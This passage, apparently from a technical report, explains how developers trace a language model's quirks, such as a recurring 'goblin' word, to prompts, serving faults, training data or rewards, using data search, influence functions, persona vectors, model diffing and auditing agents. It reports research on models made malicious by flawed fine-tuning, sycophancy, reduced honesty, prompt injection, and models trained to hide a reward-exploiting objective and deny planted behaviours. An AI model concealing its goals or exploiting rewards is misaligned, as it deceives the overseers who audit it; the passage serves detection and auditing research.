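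Other cases show why it was reasonable to suspect the frameworks. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's investigation of failed tool calls by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, was silently discarding the setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn. Moonshot corrected a configuration file, which removed the main source of the failures without retraining. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5* similarly warns, in a notice on the download page for an earlier model, that outdated configuration files may make the model perform worse.

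A model may also repeat itself because its earlier reasoning is missing from later requests, as Claude Code's users had found. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* requires developers to include that reasoning when a conversation involves tool calls, and Xiaomi's service returns an error if they leave it out.

Xiaomi's remedy was to replace the model on 25 September, which is fairly good evidence that the problem was in the weights. It isn't conclusive, because further training could also make a model cope better with a fault elsewhere. Wu and colleagues do not describe the test that Xiaomi used to identify the cause. Because Xiaomi released the weights, anyone with a copy from launch week could run the same tasks in several frameworks, with the full reasoning history and the correct configuration files. If the repetition persisted in all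 of them, the weights would be the likely cause.

Such a test would also need to allow for useful repetition, such as when an agent has to check several times whether a long job has finished. Moonshot AI recommends reminding the model that it is repeating itself only if it makes the same call with the same arguments several times in a row and the results show no progress.

### Signs of each cause

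The table lists the usual signs of each cause. These signs can be misleading when several causes act at once, as in the GPT-4o update, which combined new training with a faulty system message.

| Check | System prompt | Serving fault | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Just after a prompt edit | Just after a change to servers, software or routing | With a new model version |
| Typical symptom | One subject or manner in unrelated answers | Nonsense, stray characters or broken code, often intermittent | A recurring word or image that fits the sentence |
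| Current weights without the prompt | Oddity disappears | Oddity remains | Oddity usually remains, but may weaken |
| Older weights with the current prompt | Oddity usually appears | Oddity may appear on the faulty servers | Oddity is absent or rarer |
| Same request on other hardware | Oddity remains | Oddity often disappears | Oddity remains |

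## Tracing a quirk to training data and rewards

Once a developer has ruled out the system prompt and serving faults, the next step is to find which training examples or rewards produced the habit. Searching the data and comparing rewards take little compute and can find causes that are visible in the text. Methods that use the model's activations or gradients can find less obvious candidates, but they only give estimates. Retraining without a suspected cause is the strongest test, but it takes so much compute that developers first need the other methods to narrow the list of candidates.

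| Method | What the developer needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | The training data | Examples that contain the word or something similar |
| Reward comparison | Rollouts and a way to score them | The difference in reward that goes with the word |
| Feature search | The training data and the model's activations | Examples ranked by how strongly they show a trait |
| Influence functions | The training data and the model's gradients | Examples ranked by their estimated effect on a behaviour |
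| Retraining | A checkpoint, the original training set-up and a lot of computing power | The measured effect of removing a suspect |

### Searching the data for the word

The developer lists the word with its plurals and variants, then counts them separately in the pretraining text, the SFT examples, and the winning and losing answers in the preference data. The developer also needs a baseline rate to compare with each count. Suppose 1,200 of 2 million SFT examples (0.06%) contain "ballast", and people use the word in 0.05% of their answers to similar requests. The overall rate looks normal, but if 900 of the 1,200 examples are about household budgets, where people hardly ever use the word, the model could well be learning the habit from them.

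An exact search for "goblin" would miss the references to raccoons and pigeons that OpenAI also found. To find related cases, a program can convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the examples closest to a known case, such as a sentence that blames a bug on a goblin. Someone still has to read a sample of the results because many uses may be legitimate, as most of the references to frogs were in OpenAI's case.

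A simple word search can work as well as much more elaborate methods. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, matched or beat influence-based methods at finding the training text from which a model learned a fact. A verbal tic consists of particular words, so a word search should work at least as well for tracing one.

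A word can appear thousands of times in training data without the model overusing it, so finding it there does not establish a cause. A search of the data can also miss a habit that came from a reward if the developer did not keep the rollouts that contained the word. If the word is no more common than expected in any of the data, the rewards become the most likely cause.

### Comparing rewards with and without the word

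OpenAI's finding that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets came from a reward comparison. A developer can do the same for any word, and can add an editing test to separate the word from the style around it:

1. Select the tasks where some rollouts contain the word and others don't.
2. For each task and each reward signal, subtract the average score of the rollouts without the word from the average score of those with it.
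3. Average these differences over the tasks to get the reward uplift.
4. In each rollout with the word, replace only that word, score the answer again, and average the differences.

In symbols, the uplift over T tasks and the effect of the edit over N rollouts are

U = (1/T) Σ [average score with the word − average score without it]

E = (1/N) Σ [r(y) − r(y′)]

where y is an original answer and y′ is its edited version. U compares different answers, so it includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany the word, such as jokes or extra length. E compares two versions of the same answer and isolates the word, provided that the edit changes nothing else.

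In an invented example, a reward adds 0.20 for a playful answer and subtracts 0.02 for the word "ballast". The model writes ten answers to a question about savings:

| Answer | Number | Score | Score with "ballast" replaced by "reserve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful, with "ballast" | 4 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Plain, with "ballast" | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Playful, without "ballast" | 1 | 0.80 | – |
| Plain, without "ballast" | 4 | 0.60 | – |

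The five answers with "ballast" average 0.74 and the other five average 0.64, so U is 0.10. After the edit, the five answers that had "ballast" average 0.76, so E is −0.02. The reward favours playfulness and slightly penalises "ballast", although it seems to favour the word when judged by U alone.

Training would still spread the word. With β = 0.1, the formula for ideal training raises the share of answers containing "ballast" from 50% to 69%, because playful answers come to dominate and most of them contain it. The uplift therefore correctly predicts the spread, but it would mislead a developer about how to fix the reward, which requires changing the bonus for playfulness.

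The edit can also mislead, because replacing "a goblin in the cache" with "a fault in the cache" removes the joke along with the creature. The developer can compare it with an equally playful replacement, such as "a gnome in the cache". If the score drops for "fault" but not for "gnome", the reward probably favours playful language in general. A clumsy edit can lower any answer's score, so the developer should make similar edits to answers that never contained the word and see how much those scores change.

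For rare words, the first three steps have very little data. If a word occurs in one answer in 10,000 and the model writes eight rollouts per task, only about one task in 1,250 will have a rollout that contains it. To get more data, the developer can insert the word into existing answers and rescore them. A reward comparison doesn't detect habits that came from example answers, so a result near zero doesn't rule out the SFT data as the source.

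### Finding out what preference data rewards

A reward model may favour a style because of the preference data it learned from. Testing suspected features of that data one by one misses any that nobody has thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find such features automatically and applies it to seven public datasets.

They convert both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other, which gives a list of numbers representing how the answers differ. They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split these differences into 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model labels 300 pairs using only that description, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match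 the feature's values. Finally, they estimate how much each feature affects which answer wins:

Pr(answer A wins) = σ(a + bz + cℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number into a probability. People often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ, any feature common in long answers would seem popular.

On Arena, answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often than similar answers without them. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Arena and Reddit, but less likely in HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so changing the mixture could make a model joke more without anyone intending it.

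Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, but a reward model can still learn them. In one dataset, answers that mentioned sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Most annotators were centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggested that the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on this data might penalise sustainability even where it is relevant. It could also learn to give a harmless word an undeserved bonus in the same way.

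The researchers also tested whether changing the data would change the reward model. Arena users often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, so the researchers reversed the preference in up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed. This is good evidence that those cases contributed heavily to the problem.

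With only 32 features per dataset, the method is too coarse to detect most single words. It would probably detect "uses whimsical comparisons" much more readily than "goblin". The features also achieved only about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices, so they don't describe everything the data rewards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead puts an SAE inside the reward model and sorts its features by whether they match or oppose human preferences, so developers can inspect the features the reward model itself uses.

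### Searching for examples that show a trait

SFT data has no losing answers to compare with, so developers need another way to find examples that push a model towards a style. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors for this and other purposes. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

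1. Write instructions that ask for the trait and instructions that ask for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. They used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait.
3. Have a judge score the answers, and discard those that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
4. Average the activations over the words of the remaining answers, and subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

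To search for nautical language, a developer would extract a vector v by asking for answers in the style of a sailor and in a plain style. Chen and colleagues' measure, the projection difference, then scores each training example as

D = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the prompt, y is the example answer, y′ is what the model would currently write, and a(x, y) is the average activation for that answer. The score is high if the example is much more nautical than the model's own answer. It is near zero if the model already writes that way, since the example would then teach it little.

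Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors could identify fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait. Kowal and colleagues tested this measure and several others on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half containing flaws such as bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. Training on such data can make a model express malice in unrelated conversations. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models, and had a language model judge how "evil" they were.

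Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on all of them. In the insecure code dataset, training on a selected subset gave an evil score about ten times as high as the roughly 1% from the full data. But the vector-based measures became less reliable when the examples looked unlike the trait. On the mathematics mistakes, the simplest version, which uses only v · a(x, y), sometimes failed completely.

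That simplest version did best on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a base model on all the conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the measure ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

None of these tests involved a verbal tic, which is harder to detect with an average over a whole answer. One mention of a goblin in 300 words barely changes that average. SAE features suit this case better because a developer can look for a feature's highest value at any word. A feature for mischievous creatures may also respond to trolls and raccoons, which a search for "goblin" would miss, but the SAE may not have such a feature. Humour can also be difficult to capture with a vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues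 could extract a working vector for evil very early in a model's pretraining, but their humour vector barely worked by the end of pretraining.

#### A case from Claude Opus 4.6

Activations can also help developers decide what to search for. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using a tool that translates activations into written descriptions. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it. In one, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

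The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from misleading clues. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign prompts into English for the SFT data but left the answers untranslated, and they later found matching examples. This hypothesis let them search for English prompts paired with foreign-language answers, whereas a search for Russian text alone would also have returned ordinary Russian conversations. The tool's descriptions often contain made-up details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses and then checking those by other means. Finding the faulty data strongly supports their explanation, but measuring how much the data contributed would require retraining the model without it.

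### Influence functions

Activations show what an example resembles, but not how training on it would change the model. Influence functions, a method from statistics that researchers later adapted to language models, estimate that change for each example.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on a training example z, a number that is lower when the model predicts the example better. Training looks for parameters that minimise the average loss. Suppose that the developer gives z a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the changes in the gradient have to cancel:

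H Δθ + ε ∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and ∇ stands for the gradient. Solving for the change in the parameters gives Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). Now let φ(θ) measure the habit, for instance as the log-probability of an answer that calls an emergency fund "ballast". The influence of z is the change in φ per unit of extra weight:

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

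A positive value means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the habit.

The Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. For example, a model might have two parameters that affect "ballast" equally, so ∇φ = (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1). Without the Hessian, A appears to have twice B's influence. But if the loss curves steeply for the first parameter, with a second derivative of 100, and gently for the second, with a second derivative of 1, then A's influence is 2/100, or 0.02, and B's is 1. B has 50 times A's influence because changing the first parameter, as A would, sharply raises the loss on many other examples.

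A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which is too large to store or invert. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes a common approximation, EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with two matrices of 16 million each, plus the corrections. Other methods avoid the Hessian. Bacha and George (2025), who work with images in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, measure the angle between the two gradients.

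#### How well the newer methods work

Even with EK-FAC, influence functions are slow. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. Projection difference took 142 seconds, and its simplest version took 57. At those speeds, scoring Olmo 3's 2.2 million SFT examples would take about 30 days with influence functions and 35 hours with the simplest version of projection difference, although a developer could divide the work between many machines.

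Influence functions also tend to select examples that share the query's words rather than its meaning. In one test, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. The features that influence functions ranked highest included legal terms, tax relief and cooking. This is a serious fault when a developer is tracing malice, but it may do less harm with a verbal tic, because then the developer is looking for the shared word.

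To reduce the problem, Kowal and colleagues replaced φ with the model's activation along a persona vector, a method they call concept influence. It took about as long as ordinary influence functions and was better at identifying harmful examples in all four flawed datasets. For the revenge query, it ranked features related to criminality and conspiracy theories highest. They also showed that projection difference is a rough approximation of concept influence that ignores the Hessian and some of the links between examples.

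*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces training data to a model's internal parts and then checks the results by changing the data. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt the idea to behaviours whose internal mechanism is unknown. They used a formula based on 75 SAE features to predict when a 3-billion-parameter model would refuse a request, then estimated how one training step on each of 200 SFT examples would change the formula. Retraining without examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the formula was right only 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer.

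Different methods can identify quite different training examples as possible causes of a quirk. The two gradient-based methods in Kowal and colleagues' tests correlated only moderately, mostly between 0.37 and 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim. A developer should therefore choose the methods before seeing the results, and trust an example more if methods of different kinds select it.

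Influence functions are also limited in cases like the goblins because the formula assumes a fixed set of examples. That assumption fits SFT well, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples, so changing one reward changes the examples it generates afterwards.

### Why the cause may not stand out

Ranking examples by their estimated influence works best when a few of them have large effects, but a word habit may come from small effects spread over thousands of examples. Suppose that 10,000 SFT examples each raise the log-odds of "ballast" by 0.0002. Together they raise the log-odds by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If each influence estimate has a typical error of 0.001, five times the true effect, the top-ranked examples will be there mostly because of estimation error. Even removing 100 examples that do contribute to the habit would lower the odds by only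 about 2%.

Adding up the estimates for the whole group solves this if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. The total effect is 2, with an error of only about 0.1. But the developer has to know which examples belong together. Kowal and colleagues grouped examples by the SAE features they share and removed whole groups, which also changed the trait. For a stylistic quirk, a group could be all the examples from one contractor or one older model. Sums can still be wrong when examples are redundant. If 5,000 of the examples are enough to teach the habit fully, removing the other 5,000 will have no effect.

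The data may also give a reader no hint of the trait. Subliminal learning is the extreme case, since a list of numbers contains no word to search for. More ordinary data can also have surprising effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues cite a model that took on a 19th-century persona after training on outdated bird names. They asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets, and the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, so it makes sense to have a model read the data as well. Ye and colleagues had looked for surprising datasets, so side effects in ordinary training data may be easier to predict.

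Gradient-based methods don't depend on what a reader can see, which may be why they held up better on the mathematics mistakes. But the data in that test still contained obvious errors, so it provides little evidence about subliminal learning.

### Retraining without the suspect

Retraining directly measures the effect of training data or a reward on a quirk, which attribution methods estimate. The developer takes a checkpoint saved before the suspected data or reward was introduced and trains two copies, one with it and one without, keeping everything else the same. Both copies then answer the same prompts, and the effect is the difference in how often the quirk appears.

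Deleting examples also removes anything else the model learned from them, so replacing "ballast" in them with an ordinary word changes less. If the developer has to delete them, training a third copy without an equally large random selection of examples will show how much of the difference comes from having less data. Adding the suspected cause to a clean training run will also show whether it can produce the habit there.

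One pair of runs isn't enough to show that the suspect caused the habit. In some of Clark and colleagues' experiments on sentence length, the model's preference depended almost entirely on the random seed. Suppose a habit develops by chance in half of all runs. Even if the suspect has no effect, there is a 25% chance that the habit will appear in the run with the suspect but not in the run without it. The chance of this happening in all of four pairs is about 0.4%.

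The goblin quirk has two suspected causes, the Nerdy reward and the recycled rollouts in the SFT data. A full test therefore needs four versions of the model: one with both causes, one with neither, and one for each cause alone. Developers would need all four to tell whether each cause multiplies the other's effect, as in the earlier invented case of "ballast".

This work takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, reports that checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or almost eight months on a single chip. A developer can reduce the time by repeating only a short stretch of training or using a smaller model, but models of different sizes may respond differently, as the two sizes of OLMo 2 did.

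Companies sometimes remove a suspected cause from their next model instead. Ye and colleagues describe a dataset of business skills that looked like ordinary training data but was found, after Claude Opus 4.7 launched, to have made the model less honest. Anthropic left the training component involved out of Opus 4.8, along with its material on resisting hostile AI agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was markedly more honest when working as an agent, but somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack the model. Removing the component would be expected to cause both changes, but Opus 4.8 also had other improvements, so the comparison can't show how much of either change the removal caused.

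## Comparing a model's internals before and after training

Searching data and rewards works best when developers already know which word to look for. They can use model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what training changed, without knowing the word. Model diffing is good at finding narrow changes, such as training on a single topic, and it has sometimes identified an internal feature that causes a behaviour. There is much less evidence that it can find a rare verbal tic in a model that has gone through broad commercial training.

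Suppose a new version of a model writes "ballast" far more often than the old one. The developer would:

1. Run both versions on the same text and record their activations at the same layer.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other, or train a tool that describes both sets with shared features.
3. Rank the features by how much they changed.
4. Read the top ones by looking at the text that activates them most, or at the words they make more likely.
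5. Strengthen each candidate in the old version, suppress it in the new one, and count "ballast" in the answers.

The first four steps establish only a correlation. A feature for ships might become more active just because the new version has read more about ships. The fifth step tests for a causal effect by suppressing a feature in the new version. If the word disappears and the answers are otherwise normal, the feature contributes to the habit. Even then, the developer doesn't know which data or reward changed the feature.

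### Subtracting activations

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much simple subtraction can reveal. They ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

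δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

To interpret δ, they inserted it into the model's activations on a short artificial prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answered ordinary requests.

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the standard demonstration of subliminal learning. The predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a "cozy cat coffee". The activations revealed a trait that nobody could have found by reading the training data.

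The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of which had learned false facts or bad advice. They gave the readings to an agent running on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that had no readings but could send 50 prompts did so for 39%. The agent with the readings did less well on specifics, earning one of the top two grades out of five for only 30% of the models.

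To check whether δ mattered to the model's behaviour, the researchers replaced the part of the new model's activation that lies along δ with the old model's:

h′ = h_new − [(h_new − h_old) · δ / |δ|²] δ

All three tested models then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always favoring text about baking, even when the input is about something else.

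If so, varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A goblin habit that a model picked up during training on many kinds of task would probably be hard to see in the average difference between the two versions' internals. Comparing the versions on prompts that bring out goblins should work better, but the developer would have to know about the habit first.

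### Crosscoders and their false discoveries

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models at once. For a text x, it computes one strength f(x) for each feature, then uses these strengths to reconstruct both models' activations. Each feature has a separate direction d in each model:

h_old(x) ≈ Σ f(x) d_old

h_new(x) ≈ Σ f(x) d_new

The sums run over the features, and each model also has a constant term. If a feature's d_old has zero length and its d_new is long, the feature seems to exist only in the new model.

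*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025), by some of the researchers from the subtraction study, found that many of these apparent discoveries are false. It attributes them to the penalty that crosscoders normally use to keep the number of active features low. The penalty for each feature is f(x) × (|d_old| + |d_new|), which causes two problems.

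Complete shrinkage occurs when the crosscoder's penalty removes a weak feature entirely from one model. As a simplified example, suppose a feature contributes c to a model's activations and the crosscoder reconstructs w of it. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the crosscoder minimises (c − w)² + 0.5w, so the best w is c − 0.25, or zero if c is below 0.25. If a "ballast" feature contributes 0.2 in the old model and 1 in the new one, its w would be 0 and 0.75 respectively, so it would look new even though the old model already had it.

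The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a separate feature for each model. The penalty is the same whether it uses one shared feature or two separate ones, so it doesn't discourage this. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features that pointed in exactly the same direction, even though each was supposedly exclusive to a different model.

One study compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of these also helped to explain the base model's activations. A variant called BatchTopK, which drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, largely avoided this mislabelling.

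Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features had a causal effect. They added sets of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest. Over whole answers, even the full set of features closed only 59% of the gap, so both crosscoders missed much of what chat training had changed.

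Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. Any base model's training data mentions goblins, so later training probably changed how readily GPT-5 models mention them. Similarly, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining could still steer the finished model. A developer who looked only for features exclusive to the new version could easily miss the cause of a verbal tic.

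### From a changed feature to a cause

OpenAI avoided this limitation by applying one SAE to both versions of a model and comparing how active each feature was. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious in unrelated conversations after fine-tuning on bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They selected the 1,000 of the SAE's 2.1 million features whose average activation on 44 test prompts had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour.

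The most effective feature represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned versions less so. The suppression result is better evidence about the cause, because a feature that can produce a behaviour when strengthened may have played no part in the original problem. The researchers also limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, since strong enough steering will disrupt almost any behaviour.

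Features that training weakened can matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several of the features that weakened most in the misaligned models related to helpful assistants and were causally linked to good behaviour. Similarly, a model might start to mention goblins because training weakened a feature for plain technical writing. Developers who looked only for strengthened features would miss this.

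The features that change most may also have nothing to do with the behaviour. To address this, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. For a feature with direction d, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

A = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The loss falls as the answer becomes more probable. A feature therefore scores high if it is unusually active and if strengthening it would make the answer more probable.

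Suppose an answer compares an emergency fund to ballast. A feature for ships is 5 units above its average activity, and its g · d is −0.01, so its attribution is 0.05. A feature for whimsical comparisons is 1 unit above its average, but its g · d is −0.8, so its attribution is 0.8. The whimsy feature therefore had about 16 times the estimated effect on the answer, even though the ships feature was further above its average.

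Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged A over the prompt, then subtracted the score for an answer to the same prompt that didn't show the behaviour. This method needs only one version of the model. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model that was sometimes malicious and 148 pairs from one that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, steering could change the behaviour with more of the top 100 features by attribution than of the top 100 by difference in activation.

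The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responded most strongly to heated political writing, and steering with it increased malicious answers by 53% and undue validation by 40%. Complaints that users see as unrelated can therefore share an internal cause. The method should also work for verbal tics, because a developer can easily collect pairs of answers with and without the word "goblin", but neither case study tested this.

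Attribution only estimates a feature's effect, and it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature changes. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared several attribution methods on 116 SAE features in GPT-2 Small, a much older model. In one set-up, the methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. But they correlated at most 0.28 with the size of steering's actual effect, and they did not reliably predict its direction.

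Part of that mismatch may come from the study's design, because the scores explained the output of a small classifier attached to the model, while the steering test measured the model's own word choices. OpenAI's method scores the model's own answers, so it may do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement between attribution methods as a substitute for steering.

### Looking for a quirk nobody has named

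OpenAI's researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but a developer looking for an unknown quirk may do better to start with the model's answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model described the differences between the answers. In the other, the researchers ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE attached and looked for features that appeared more often in one model's answers.

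Both methods found undocumented changes in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in a preview, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The two methods were about equally accurate, although the SAE tended to describe the change in terms of punctuation marks. Neither detected an assumption planted in another model that the user was a woman, because the model hardly ever expressed it. Both methods could also miss a rare word, because a set of 1,000 answers may not contain it.

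The best example of an SAE finding an accidental tic comes from training data. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE to 10,000 of the examples used to fine-tune the open model Tulu 3. They looked for prompt features that tended to occur with particular answer features, and found that mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a "hope" feature in the answers. Many of the mathematics answers contained "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data for correlations didn't find this one.

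The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training examples. Tulu 3 learned it and also used it in some programming tasks, especially those with several parts and a named character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model, never used it. Jiang and colleagues didn't retrain Tulu 3 without the phrase, but the phrase is so specific that its presence in both the training data and Tulu 3's answers leaves little doubt about where the model learned it.

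They also used the SAE to compare five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. In responses to 185 role-play requests, newer models were more likely to treat objects as if they were people, and GPT-5 almost always did. This might be related to its successors attributing software faults to goblins, but role-play encourages such language and the study didn't look for a cause.

### Tests with planted quirks

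Nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's quirks, so researchers can't tell how many a tool misses. They get around this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the model had an objective related to exploiting its reward and was trained to keep it secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in that game found the objective.

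Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data succeeded 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on early guesses. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. In one run, the agent found signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in chat. However, Anthropic had also used this task to develop the agents, so the results may be too favourable.

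AuditBench covers far more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This made 56 models.

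The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made 10 guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool given to the agent in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
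| Many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to produce many varied prompts and don't look inside the target model. Part of their advantage comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce those documents when asked to continue a text. On those models, the success rate with text openings exceeded 80%. The gains were much smaller on models trained on demonstrations.

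Tools that use the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on the weaker concealment method, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. In one case, an SAE helped the agent detect a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone, but supplying the first words of many answers worked in 15 of 16.

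The agents sometimes misread the evidence they had. When one model became peppier, summaries from the automated audit directly described its rising enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools better.

None of AuditBench's internal tools compared the target with the original Llama. The agents in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had that comparison, and it more than doubled their success rate. The two studies used different models and scoring, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. But the studies suggest that looking inside a model helps most when the investigator also has an earlier version, as developers normally do.

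### Why planted quirks may be easier to find

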